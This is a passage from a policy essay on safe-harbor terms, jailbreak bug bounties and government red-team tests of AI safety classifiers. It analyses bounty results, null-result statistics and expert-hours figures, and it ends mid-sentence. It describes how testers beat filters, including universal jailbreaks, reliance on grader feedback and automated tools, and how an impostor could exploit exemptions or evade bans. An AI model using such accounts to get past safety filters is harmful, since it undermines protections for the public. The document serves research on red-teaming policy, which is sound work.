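The bug bounty platform HackerOne helped write the 2025 paper. Two of its staff, Cohen and Sherrets, argued in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the lack of clear legal protection was a significant barrier to research. HackerOne announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026, a standard statement that its customers can adopt for their own AI systems (HackerOne, 2026).

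HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The statement defines good-faith research to include testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as for a flaw or vulnerability. A researcher therefore doesn't have to argue that a jailbreak is a security flaw, though she might have to under the Justice Department's policy.

| Issue | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's statement |
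|---|---|---|
| Legal action by the company | Company promises not to threaten or bring it | Company promises not to bring it or report the researcher |
| Terms that forbid the research | Company waives them for that research | Company grants an exemption "on a limited basis" |
| Account suspensions | Company tries to avoid them, hears appeals and restores accounts | No provision |
| Legal action by someone else | Company makes known that the research was in good faith | Same, if the researcher asks and the company has the information |
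| Deciding good faith | Company can't have sole discretion | No procedure for disputes |

The statement doesn't mention suspensions, bans or appeals. A researcher could argue that a company has no grounds to ban her for breaking terms it exempted her from. That reading is reasonable, but the phrase "on a limited basis" leaves room for dispute. The argument also wouldn't stop an automated system from suspending her account, and the statement doesn't require the company to restore it.

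The company's promises apply to research on its own systems that the researcher reports to it while the program is active. A researcher who attacks a filter for a month without success may think she has nothing to report, but her account history looks as suspicious as that of someone who succeeded. To be safe, she should send the company a short summary of her failed attempts.

In a guide for its customers, HackerOne further recommends that a company not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree about good faith, they should look to best practices. This is good advice, but the statement itself only tells researchers to ask the company beforehand about conduct that might not qualify. HackerOne also explains that adopting the statement doesn't change which systems a program covers, so a researcher still has to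 check that the chatbot is covered.

It isn't clear whether any leading AI developer has adopted the statement. HackerOne's announcement and guide don't name any. The announcement lists Anthropic among the organizations that use HackerOne, but customers have to choose the AI safe harbor separately, while HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programs. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research, and that neither had responded to its request for comment by publication. Companies that adopt the statement display a badge on their HackerOne page, which researchers can check before they start.

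### Adapting the design to jailbreak studies

Existing proposals cover many kinds of AI research, from tests for bias to searches for leaked data. A company that wanted to protect jailbreak studies in particular would have to settle several details.

It makes sense to offer legal protection to anyone who follows the rules, including people who never applied, but to exempt only registered researchers from bans. A company can decide whether to sue after a study ends, but if it delays a ban, an attacker may get what he wants within hours. HackerOne's guide also recommends that legal protection apply by default, because making it depend on accepting terms creates doubt about whether earlier work is covered.

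**Identity checks.** The company needs to know that a real person will answer for misuse. It needs less assurance than when it loosens filters, because a jailbreak researcher gets the same model as everyone else. A photo ID check like the one in Anthropic's cyber program would probably be enough if she also submitted a research plan, since an ID doesn't show why she is testing. A university or nonprofit could also check her identity and give the company only a code, so that a critic of the company could test its product without revealing her name to it.

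**Query limits.** A tight limit on messages would ruin many studies, because most of a jailbreaker's messages fail. A limit on harmful answers would be more useful. A researcher can show that a jailbreak is broad with about ten answers on unrelated subjects, while the attacker in Anthropic's 2025 scenario needs dozens that together explain how to make a weapon. The company could require the researcher to stop and report after the tenth harmful answer. It would have to rely partly on the researcher's own count, because its filters will have missed some of the most important answers.

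The safe harbor has to exclude content that is illegal to produce, such as child sexual abuse material. If it also excluded chemical and biological weapons, outsiders couldn't test some of the most important filters. A better rule is to allow these subjects but have researchers and the developer agree on test questions that the filters block even though the answers aren't dangerous.

**Harmful answers.** The 2024 proposal requires researchers to delete other people's data, but it has no detailed rules for storing dangerous text that a model has written. A rule from the AI company Cohere, whose policy Longpre and colleagues quote, could fill part of this gap. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models, but testers had to immediately report any output that broke its policy and could use it only to document the results responsibly. A safe harbor could also limit who may see such answers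 and set a date for deleting them.

However, if a researcher reports a jailbreak immediately and the company fixes it within an hour, she can't measure how many other questions it would have worked on. The company could let her finish a short, agreed set of questions first, or keep an unchanged copy of the filters for her to test while it fixes the public product. If the first answer is truly dangerous, the company should fix the jailbreak before she continues the study.

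A thirty-day appeal is too long for most jailbreak studies, because the filters may have changed by the time the researcher regains access. A company that has already approved her plan only has to compare it with her recent queries, which should take a few days. It would need separate staff for this, so that her case didn't wait behind ordinary appeals.

An independent reviewer is the fairest judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, but the reviewer can't do much without the account's logs, which the company holds. The rules should require the company to hand over the flagged queries and its reasons. They should also leave as little as possible to judgment, because a reviewer can establish whether a researcher asked about an unregistered topic much more easily than whether her intentions were good. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests the rules could refer to best practices from an outside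 standards body, so the company wouldn't be applying only its own idea of good research.

### Objections

#### Attackers will pose as researchers

An attacker could register a fake study and use the exemption to keep his account. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protections depend on following the law and the disclosure policy, and that checking with a university would rule out most malicious applicants. The reply works well for lawsuits, because an impostor who misuses what he learns has broken the conditions and the company can still sue him. It works less well for bans, because he may already have the information he wanted by the time anyone discovers the lie.

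How much he gains depends on how much bans would have slowed him down. In the earlier invented example, with eight lost accounts and three days to replace each one, an exemption would save him 24 days. But he would still have to beat the same filters as everyone else, and he would also have to pass an identity check and stay within his registered topics. If the limit on harmful answers worked, he would have to stop after ten such answers.

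Klyman and colleagues go further and argue that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This is too strong. Testing doesn't create the flaws, but an exemption could help an impostor find them sooner. The 2024 paper was more careful. It predicted that the benefits would outweigh the risk of misuse, but acknowledged that others might disagree and called for more empirical study of the tradeoff.

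#### Exemptions weaken monitoring

An AI company that stops banning certain accounts might also stop monitoring them, though it doesn't have to. Registration can even make monitoring easier. If someone who registered a study of chemistry filters starts asking how to break into a power company's network, the AI company has a good reason to suspend the account.

Account theft is harder to deal with, because an attacker who takes over a jailbreak researcher's account may ask questions that look just like hers. On a nurse's account, a sudden interest in nerve agents would stand out. The company can reduce this risk by limiting each exemption to certain dates and topics, and by contacting the researcher through another channel if her login location or methods change abruptly. Some risk would remain, which is a good reason to keep exemptions short.

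#### Companies will keep the final say

The company writes the terms of even a generous safe harbor. It chooses which products to include, and it may be able to change the rules for future studies. Under the 2024 proposal, it can't be the only judge of good faith and can't limit research to protect its own interests. But a researcher would struggle to prove that embarrassment was the real reason for a suspension, and the promise to make "all reasonable efforts" gives the company some room to excuse a mistake.

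Outside review and published decisions would help. If a company had to report that it had suspended 40 registered researchers and that reviewers had reversed 30 of those decisions, the public could judge how well the promise was working. Researchers can also protect themselves by getting the terms in writing for the full length of the study. None of this forces an unwilling company to take part. Klyman and colleagues report that several companies were waiting for the government to act, which suggests that some will take part only if the law requires it.

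#### Vetting favors well-known institutions

Longpre and colleagues found that access to company programs already seemed to depend on connections. There was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and people without contacts sometimes heard nothing back. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no reply. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker added that people outside elite institutions worry about losing their accounts and hurting their chances of a job at the companies.

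Letting many organizations vet researchers would make a company's personal contacts less important. The paper's list of suitable organizations includes nonprofits such as EleutherAI and Masakhane as well as major universities. But the first test in its appendix is whether the account belongs to someone at a recognized institution, so an independent researcher fails it however good her plan is.

The design should also admit researchers who don't belong to an institution. A nonprofit could sponsor them after reading their plans and checking their identity, or the company could accept them directly, as Anthropic does for its cyber program. A company that already loosens its filters for individuals who show a photo ID would find it hard to justify barring them from testing its ordinary filters.

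### A student suspended midway through a study

Suppose a computer science student plans to spend six weeks testing a chatbot's chemistry filter. She has chosen ten questions that the filter blocks even though their answers are harmless. No professor supervises the project, and her college isn't on any company's list of approved institutions. On day 20, after she has sent 900 messages and gotten past the filter twice, the company suspends her account.

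If a company has no safe harbor for jailbreak research, a researcher whom it penalizes can use the ordinary appeals process. She would have to admit that she broke the rules on purpose, and she has no promise that the company won't use the admission against her.

If the company has adopted HackerOne's statement and its program covers the chatbot, the researcher is in a better legal position. She can report her two successes and explain the failed attempts, and the company has promised not to sue her for good-faith research. But the statement gives her no way to get her account back.

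The main text of the 2024 proposal supports an appeal whenever a company suspends public-interest research, but the procedure in the appendix would do little to help her. If she hasn't registered, the company can suspend her without further review. If she has registered, she still fails the affiliation test. She can appeal, but no department head will vouch for her. Even if she wins after 30 days, she gets her account back on day 50, eight days after the study was due to end.

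With the changes suggested here, she would register before day one. A nonprofit would check her ID, read her ten questions and agree to sponsor her, and the company would approve the plan in writing. The company might still suspend her by mistake on day 20. She would then stop testing and send her registration number to the appeals staff, who would compare her 900 messages with the plan. If the messages matched it, she would get her account back by about day 23.

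Before continuing, she would repeat her control prompts to check whether the filters had changed while she was away. She would also record the suspension in her results, because it shows how many messages the company let through before acting.

The reviewer should uphold the suspension if her logs show work far outside the plan, such as dozens of detailed questions about making one particular nerve agent, or if she opened a second account under another name to keep testing during the appeal. But a handful of messages slightly outside the plan would be a poor reason to end the study. The reviewer could ask her to explain them, have the plan corrected, and restore the account with a warning that further departures need approval first.

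## Using jailbreak bounties as limited exemptions

A researcher who can't find a company with a suitable safe harbor can apply to a jailbreak bounty instead. The company running the bounty invites people to attack its safeguards and pays those who succeed, so it has little reason to ban them for trying. But it also chooses the model, the questions and the definition of success, and it may require participants to keep their results secret.

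### What an invitation covers

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) is a typical example. Applicants gave their name, affiliation and track record, and described their plan in 150 words. OpenAI also invited people from a list of biology red-teamers it had already vetted. Everyone it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). From September 16, 2025, they could try to make GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to do so with a single prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts.

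The permission can be very narrow. The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), let participants attack GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a version of the company's coding agent. Someone who tried the same prompt in ChatGPT, or asked about hacking instead of biology, would have been acting without permission.

The definition of success was just as strict. One prompt had to get answers to all five questions in this round, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. If results on each question are independent, a prompt that works on 80% of such questions has a 33% chance of clearing five and an 11% chance of clearing ten. Such a prompt would be very useful to an attacker but would usually miss the main prize, so somebody may have found a broad jailbreak even if nobody wins.

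Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a jailbreak prevents some arguments. When Anthropic rejected Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, the two sides had no agreed test to settle it. In a bounty, both would have known which questions counted and how much detail an answer needed.

Protection from bans is mostly implied. Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking without prior authorization, and an invitation to attack a model presumably counts as authorization. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its public announcements not to ban participants. OpenAI requires applicants to have an existing ChatGPT account, and it has banned its own red-teamers before, when it sent their traffic through normal enforcement. Participants should ask for written confirmation that the enforcement team knows which accounts they are using.

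### The main programs

Anthropic's programs have varied more than OpenAI's. It already had an invite-only bounty for its released models when it announced one for a system it hadn't yet deployed in August 2024 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). In February 2025 it ran a public challenge. That May, Anthropic (2025) invited researchers to attack unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and when the program ended it moved the researchers to the classifiers protecting the newly released Claude Opus 4. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private program.

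| Program | Target | Who may join | Protection from bans | Top reward | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Prototype | Selected applicants | Implied by the invitation | $15,000 | Not stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Public demo | Anyone | Implied; attacks went to a demo | $20,000 | After written notice from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, from May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers, then the live product | Earlier participants and selected applicants | Implied by the invitation | $25,000, then $26,000 | Not stated in the announcement |
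| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber channel, 2026 | Live product | Security researchers | None announced | None announced | Not stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Live product (GPT-5) | Vetted list and selected applicants | Implied by acceptance | $25,000 | NDA |
| OpenAI, ongoing since July 2026 | Live product (GPT-5.6 onward) | Selected applicants | Implied by acceptance | $50,000 | NDA |

A researcher who wants to measure a product's robustness should first check which system a bounty targets. Someone who spent 100 hours on Anthropic's 2024 prototype learned a lot about a system that customers never used. OpenAI's bounties and Anthropic's program for Claude Opus 4 are closer to what that researcher needs, because participants attack filters already in use.

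Even then, a bounty's target model can change. OpenAI ended testing of GPT-5.5 on July 27, 2026, leaving only GPT-5.6 in the program, and said it would tell participating researchers about later changes. Outsiders may therefore not know which model the bounty covers at a given time.

### Anthropic's prototype test

The 2024 program produced the most detailed published results. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues explain that Claude 3 Opus scored most applicants from one to five on effort, skill and ethics, and that Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. Those admitted included newcomers, professors and full-time bug hunters. Of the people invited, 183 were active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

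Participants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a helpful-only model. Anthropic described the system's design to participants and, for most of the program, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once. A real attacker would get no such help, so in this respect the test was harder on the filters than a real attack would be.

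Anthropic received 113 reports and analyzed 85, after discarding those that were irrelevant, attacked the wrong subject or duplicated a later submission. None answered all ten questions. Only four reports got a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest, so a company could make the same filter look much stronger or weaker by choosing different questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

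Anthropic often describes the test as more than 3,000 hours of work, which is the low end of an estimate. The researchers divided time into short slots and counted those in which each participant had sent a query. They chose the slot length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If participants overstated their hours, the estimate is too high.

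The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude app traffic, so its success doesn't show that a filter users would tolerate can resist jailbreaks equally well.

### The public challenge

Anyone could join the eight-question public challenge, which ran on a demo version of Claude from February 3 to 10, 2025. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough. Two days after the start, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

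The filters held for five days. Over the last two days of the challenge, four participants or teams got through all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. Another winner's method was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and he had to feed the model parts of the last answer. The other two winners relied on several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised.

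HackerOne and Anthropic both say 339 people took part. But in Anthropic's chart of the results, 339 is the number who passed the first question. More people may have tried that question and failed, so the share of entrants who succeeded could be lower than 4 in 339.

Anthropic argues that the demo was easier to beat than a real product would be. The grader gave instant feedback, and the winners relied on it heavily, needing at least 40 rounds on the sixth question. A criminal would have to test an answer by following it in a laboratory. The filters also stayed the same all week. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could take months instead of the week that participants had.

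### Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's accounts of whether testers found a universal jailbreak seem to conflict. Sharma and colleagues reported that no one found one in the prototype test. But in its January 2026 post on the next generation of classifiers, Anthropic wrote that it had run a bug bounty on the first generation "in which one universal jailbreak was found".

The post most likely refers to the public challenge, which HackerOne helped run. The challenge offered cash prizes and produced exactly one jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. If so, both statements are true, but they describe different systems. The prototype withstood its testing but blocked far more harmless traffic than the demo, which was jailbroken.

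Even a count of one is too low for the first generation as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues describe further bounty testing of a first-generation system, in which four attacks got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants reported needing an average of 27 hours to find them. The paper compares four systems by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions at that level of detail.

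| System | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 at half detail |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 at half detail, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None at full detail |

The last column mixes two standards. For the two later systems, Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty participant matched an unprotected model's detail on every question. That is much harder than reaching half the detail. Anthropic paid participants in the prototype test once they reached half, so they had no financial reason to go further. If the payment rule was similar for the later systems, some participants may have stopped once they had earned the payment.

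The word "universal" is also used loosely. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain, but the bounties required an answer to every question. In nine prototype reports, the jailbreaks got answers to at least seven of the ten questions at half detail. These failed the test but would meet the looser definition.

Something similar applies to the final system, which Anthropic describes as its most robust. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or about 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the first generation. But a rate based on a single vulnerability is very uncertain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The new system is probably better, as the other tests of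 it also suggest, but these counts don't prove it.

The two-stage cascade is the clearest case against relying on a bounty alone. No participant in its bounty found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

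### What no success among 183 people shows

A null result can still put a limit on how easy a system is to beat. Let p be the chance that a participant finds a universal jailbreak. If participants succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 183 fail is (1 − p)^183. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest value of p that is reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/183) ≈ 0.016

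The prototype test supports a 95% upper bound of about 1.6% on each participant's chance of success. If the true chance were higher, a result with no successes would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of participants gives nearly the same bound.

Even a 1.6% chance of success per person matters, because an attacker needs only one person to succeed and share the method. If 100 more people like these had attacked the prototype, each with a 1.6% chance, the probability of at least one success would have been about 80%. The true chance per person may be far lower than 1.6%, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

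The public challenge shows how easily a null result can hide a real weakness. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four (about 1.2%) went on to pass all eight. If the prototype had been that easy to beat, there would still have been about an 11% chance that all 183 participants failed. Only one of the 339 used a universal jailbreak. At that rate, a group of 183 would fail to find one about 58% of the time.

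The bound applies only to people who try about as hard as these participants did. The 4,720 hours average about 26 for each of the 183 participants, or 18 at the bottom of the confidence interval. The winners of the public challenge needed at least 33 hours. The systems differed, but it seems likely that many of the 183 gave up before making a serious attempt. The calculation counts someone who sent 15 messages one afternoon the same as someone who worked on the problem for two months.

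If only 40 of the 183 worked for 33 hours or more, the upper bound for people that persistent would be 7.2% rather than 1.6%. A company could make its null results much more informative by publishing how many participants reached 10, 30 and 100 hours, because readers could then calculate a bound for each level of effort.

The calculation also assumes that participants resemble the people the company is worried about. They were probably better than a typical attacker in some ways, since most had jailbroken models before and all knew how the system worked. But they may have been worse than the best attackers, judging by the experts who beat the two-stage cascade with automated tools. The bound therefore can't cover a skilled team with its own software.

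Before Fable 5's release in June 2026, Anthropic ran an external bounty in which participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found one.

This evidence is more relevant than the prototype test because it concerns a model that the public later used, but it comes from less testing. Even if the 1,000 hours had come from 20 people working 50 hours each, the upper bound on each person's chance of success would be about 14%. A bounty of this size can show that a universal jailbreak is not easy to find. But thousands of skilled people could attack the model after release, and if each had even a 1% chance of finding one, some would almost certainly succeed.

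### Pay

Companies pay for jailbreaks partly because they expect that people would otherwise do something worse with them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that rewards encourage people to report jailbreaks they might otherwise have kept to themselves, sold or shared. Regular attacks also let the company continually measure how well its classifiers work.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed rewards from $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks, depending on how universal they were and how good the resulting answers were. It calculated that a skilled red-teamer who took 50 hours to find a jailbreak that earned the top reward would make $520 an hour.

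That rate applies only to people who succeed, and most don't. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour of work in the prototype test, all of it for partial successes and surveys, and about $15 in the public challenge. Security professionals can earn much more elsewhere, so the participants probably had free time, a strong interest in the problem or a wish to make a name for themselves.

OpenAI raised its top biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. Suppose a researcher expects to spend 50 hours on the bounty and could earn $100 an hour doing something else. To break even, she needs a 20% chance of winning the $25,000 reward or a 10% chance of winning the $50,000 one. Both are far above the 1.6% bound from the prototype test. The larger reward may attract more experts, but trying for it still makes financial sense only for those unusually confident of winning.

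Conventional security flaws can earn larger bounties than jailbreaks. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings in its security program (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Jailbreakers can also enter outside contests, such as Gray Swan's, which offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Before entering one, a researcher should confirm that each company has approved attacks on its models and ask whether she may practice on her own account.

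If criminals pay more than the bounty does, some people who find jailbreaks will sell to them. Anthropic planned to watch black markets for such sales and to consider raising its rewards if jailbreaks sold for more than it was offering, or if too few people were taking part. This is a sensible check, though searches of public forums and black markets may miss private sales.

### Secrecy

OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The company doesn't give a reason in its announcements, but there are good ones. Anyone could use a working biology jailbreak until OpenAI fixed it. If the test questions leaked, later participants could prepare for them, and attackers might learn what kind of information the company considers most dangerous.

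But those reasons justify secrecy only about prompts, questions and answers, and "findings" appears to include much more. A participant who finds no jailbreak after 60 hours of work may be unable to publish that result, although it would help outsiders judge the filter without helping attackers. Another who reports a jailbreak that OpenAI takes three months to fix may be unable to reveal the delay.

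This leaves OpenAI to decide what the public learns. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI doubled the reward but didn't mention whether anyone had won the earlier rewards. If someone had, the public would want to know how long it took. A lack of winners would mean little without the number of participants and the hours they spent.

Anthropic has published much more about its own bounties, including hours, payments, success rates by question and, for the public challenge, the winners' names. It asked people in the challenge to follow its disclosure policy, under which researchers may publish flaws but should wait for written notice from the company, so that it can prevent harm to customers and others. The policy sets no deadline for that notice. A bounty could easily adopt the EU Code of Practice's usual limit of 30 business days.

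The terms matter most to academics, because a doctoral student can't put a secret result in her thesis. Before she signs, she should ask for permission to publish the hours she spends, the number of queries she sends, how many questions she gets the model to answer and the dates of the test, none of which would help anyone repeat the attack. If the company refuses, she can still take part for the money or to help it fix its filters, but she shouldn't plan a study around the bounty.

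### Selection

Anthropic says it limits its bounties to invited people so that it can give them timely feedback. This is plausible, because each report in the prototype test could contain ten long technical answers, and participants expected to hear which had passed. The company said in 2024 that it hoped to open the program more widely later. Its public challenge used an automatic grader to avoid the feedback problem, but the program it launched three months later was invite-only again.

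Selection also reduces the risk of helping an attacker. Participants in the 2024 program learned how unreleased defenses worked and practiced getting past them for two months, so the company wanted people it could trust. But its ethics score was a weak check, because a dishonest applicant can write a thoughtful answer about ethics. Signed agreements and verified identities probably protect the company better, since they give it someone to pursue if a jailbreak leaks.

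The people a company trusts may not attack the way criminals do. They may avoid methods that seem unethical, such as using stolen accounts, and they have less reason to hide their activity because the company already knows who they are. If OpenAI keeps inviting people from the same vetted list, it may also keep seeing the same few styles of attack. OpenAI accepts new applicants on a rolling basis, which helps with this problem.

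### Jailbreaks that no bounty covers

Most jailbreak research falls outside these programs. Anthropic's general bug bounty on HackerOne covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. Under the policy Anthropic posted there in May 2026, jailbreaks are "out of scope", and people who find one should email the company.

The policy's safe harbor, like the one in Anthropic's disclosure policy, rules out legal action but doesn't mention account suspensions. Because jailbreaks are out of scope, someone who looks for them may not even get the promise of no legal action.

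Anthropic could protect testers' accounts mostly with procedures it already has. People in its general program must register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to every request, which lets the company identify their traffic. It could label approved jailbreak researchers' traffic the same way and tell its enforcement staff not to act against their accounts.

OpenAI's public program has a similar gap. In March 2026, the company launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security flaws, such as hidden text on a web page that takes over a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people looking for them to its private campaigns. OpenAI may still consider a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear fix, but researchers can't know beforehand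 whether what they find will qualify.

The same program does accept reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans. A researcher may earn a reward for showing that a banned user can regain access, but not for the jailbreak that would have led to the ban. Her report on evading the ban would still help OpenAI judge how much its bans slow attackers.

Anthropic has also opened two channels for jailbreaks that people have already found. The form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* accepts universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Since Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July 2026, security researchers have been able to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. Anthropic rates their severity and, according to its description of the scale, doesn't count tricks that only reveal the model's system prompt, which it publishes anyway.

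Researchers can submit jailbreaks through these channels, but it isn't clear that they have permission to search for them. Anthropic's announcements of the cyber channel don't mention an exemption from bans, and its usage policy still requires prior authorization. A security researcher might reasonably assume that a company asking for jailbreaks of Fable 5 won't punish her for looking, but she should first read the program's terms on HackerOne and, if they don't settle the question, ask Anthropic.

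Suppose a researcher wants to measure how many hours it takes to get past Fable 5.2's chemistry filters in the Claude app, using questions she has chosen, and to publish the result whether or not she succeeds. Anthropic's general bounty excludes jailbreaks, its biology form accepts only completed jailbreaks, and its HackerOne channel is for cybersecurity. An invitation to its private bounty might cover the attack, but Anthropic would choose the questions and decide what counts as success. To run her own study, she would have to negotiate a separate agreement with the company.

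## Testing through contracted evaluators and governments

AI companies already have separate testing agreements with a few organizations, the best known being the UK's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private evaluators such as the nonprofit METR also have agreements, though mostly for other kinds of testing. The company gives permission to a named organization, and the two can negotiate terms that a bounty would fix in advance, including the test questions, the accounts used and the right to publish.

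*Frontier AI Auditing* describes the arrangements between developers and evaluators as custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and warns that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

### Terms for a safeguard test

The tester needs the same combination of model, classifiers and settings that the public will get. This went wrong with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI found a universal jailbreak and OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. That may well be true, but blocking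 known jailbreaks doesn't show how long the same experts would need to find another. An agreement can reduce this risk by letting the tester keep testing after release on ordinary accounts, which have the public configuration.

The developer and the tester must also agree on how much the tester should know about the filters. AISI began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025, in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that AISI received non-public testing resources and custom configurations, and that the teams met about once a week. This helped AISI find failures that outside attackers would have found harder to reproduce.

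Inside knowledge is useful for fixing filters, but it makes the time a tester takes to break them a poor estimate of the time a criminal would need, because the criminal would have to work out the design first. An organization with enough staff could address this by having one team attack the product without inside information and another attack it with full documentation. The difference between their times would also show how much protection the company gets from keeping its design secret.

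A contract can protect testers' accounts from bans by listing them, if the company tells its enforcement staff. A custom test configuration may bypass account enforcement, so the test won't show whether the testers would have been banned. If the company wants that information, the contract should require it to run enforcement on the testers' traffic and record each ban it would have imposed.

The schedule has to leave time for testing a fix. If a tester finds a jailbreak on day three of a two-week test and the company takes 10 days to respond, the upper end of Anthropic's 2025 estimate, the tester has one day left to attack the new version. The contract should add days for retesting whenever the company changes the filters.

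Finally, the contract should guarantee the right to publish the basic facts a bounty participant would ask for, such as hours and dates, along with the version tested and whether anyone retested the fix.

### Expert hours in AISI's tests

For certain types of harmful request, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. This matches the increase that Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described in his talk.

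| System | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier of the two models | About 10 minutes |
| Later of the two models | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyber safeguards, April 2026 | 6 hours |
| Fable 5, cyber safeguards, before its June 2026 release | None found in thousands of hours by several groups |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps.

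The time needed to jailbreak a system depends heavily on the subject. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that advertises the five-hour figure may have left most of its other filters weak. Davies also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, and that his team could break every system it tested.

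More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributed improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. If he is right, a company can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

Luck also affects how long a jailbreak takes to find, so a single timing can mislead. Suppose that success is equally likely in every minute of work and that two models are equally hard to jailbreak. If a team attacks each of them once, the chance that the later model takes at least 40 times as long as the earlier one is

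1/(1 + 40) ≈ 2.4%

The 40-fold difference is therefore probably real even if AISI timed each model only once, unless it picked the most striking pair from a long list. But a single timing gives only a very rough estimate of a model's average. Under the same assumption, if one jailbreak took six hours to find, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 1.6 to 237 hours.

A count of expert hours also leaves out automated work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's team using its own software to send a model thousands of prompts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Six hours is therefore the time needed by experts who already have good tools, and an attacker might spend weeks building similar ones.

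Better tools can also make improvements in the filters look smaller than they are. If AISI's tools had made its staff twice as fast between the two tests, jailbreaking the later model would have taken 14 hours with the old tools, and the true improvement would have been about 80-fold. To separate the two effects, AISI could attack an old model again with its new tools, if the company still offered that model with its original filters.

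### The tests of Fable 5

In the weeks before Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026, the US government, AISI, several private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak and that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model already deployed. AISI had quickly succeeded with single-message cyber requests, but this evidently didn't count as a universal jailbreak.

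If "thousands" means 2,000 hours, and every hour had the same chance of success, then a result with no successes gives a 95% lower bound on the average time needed:

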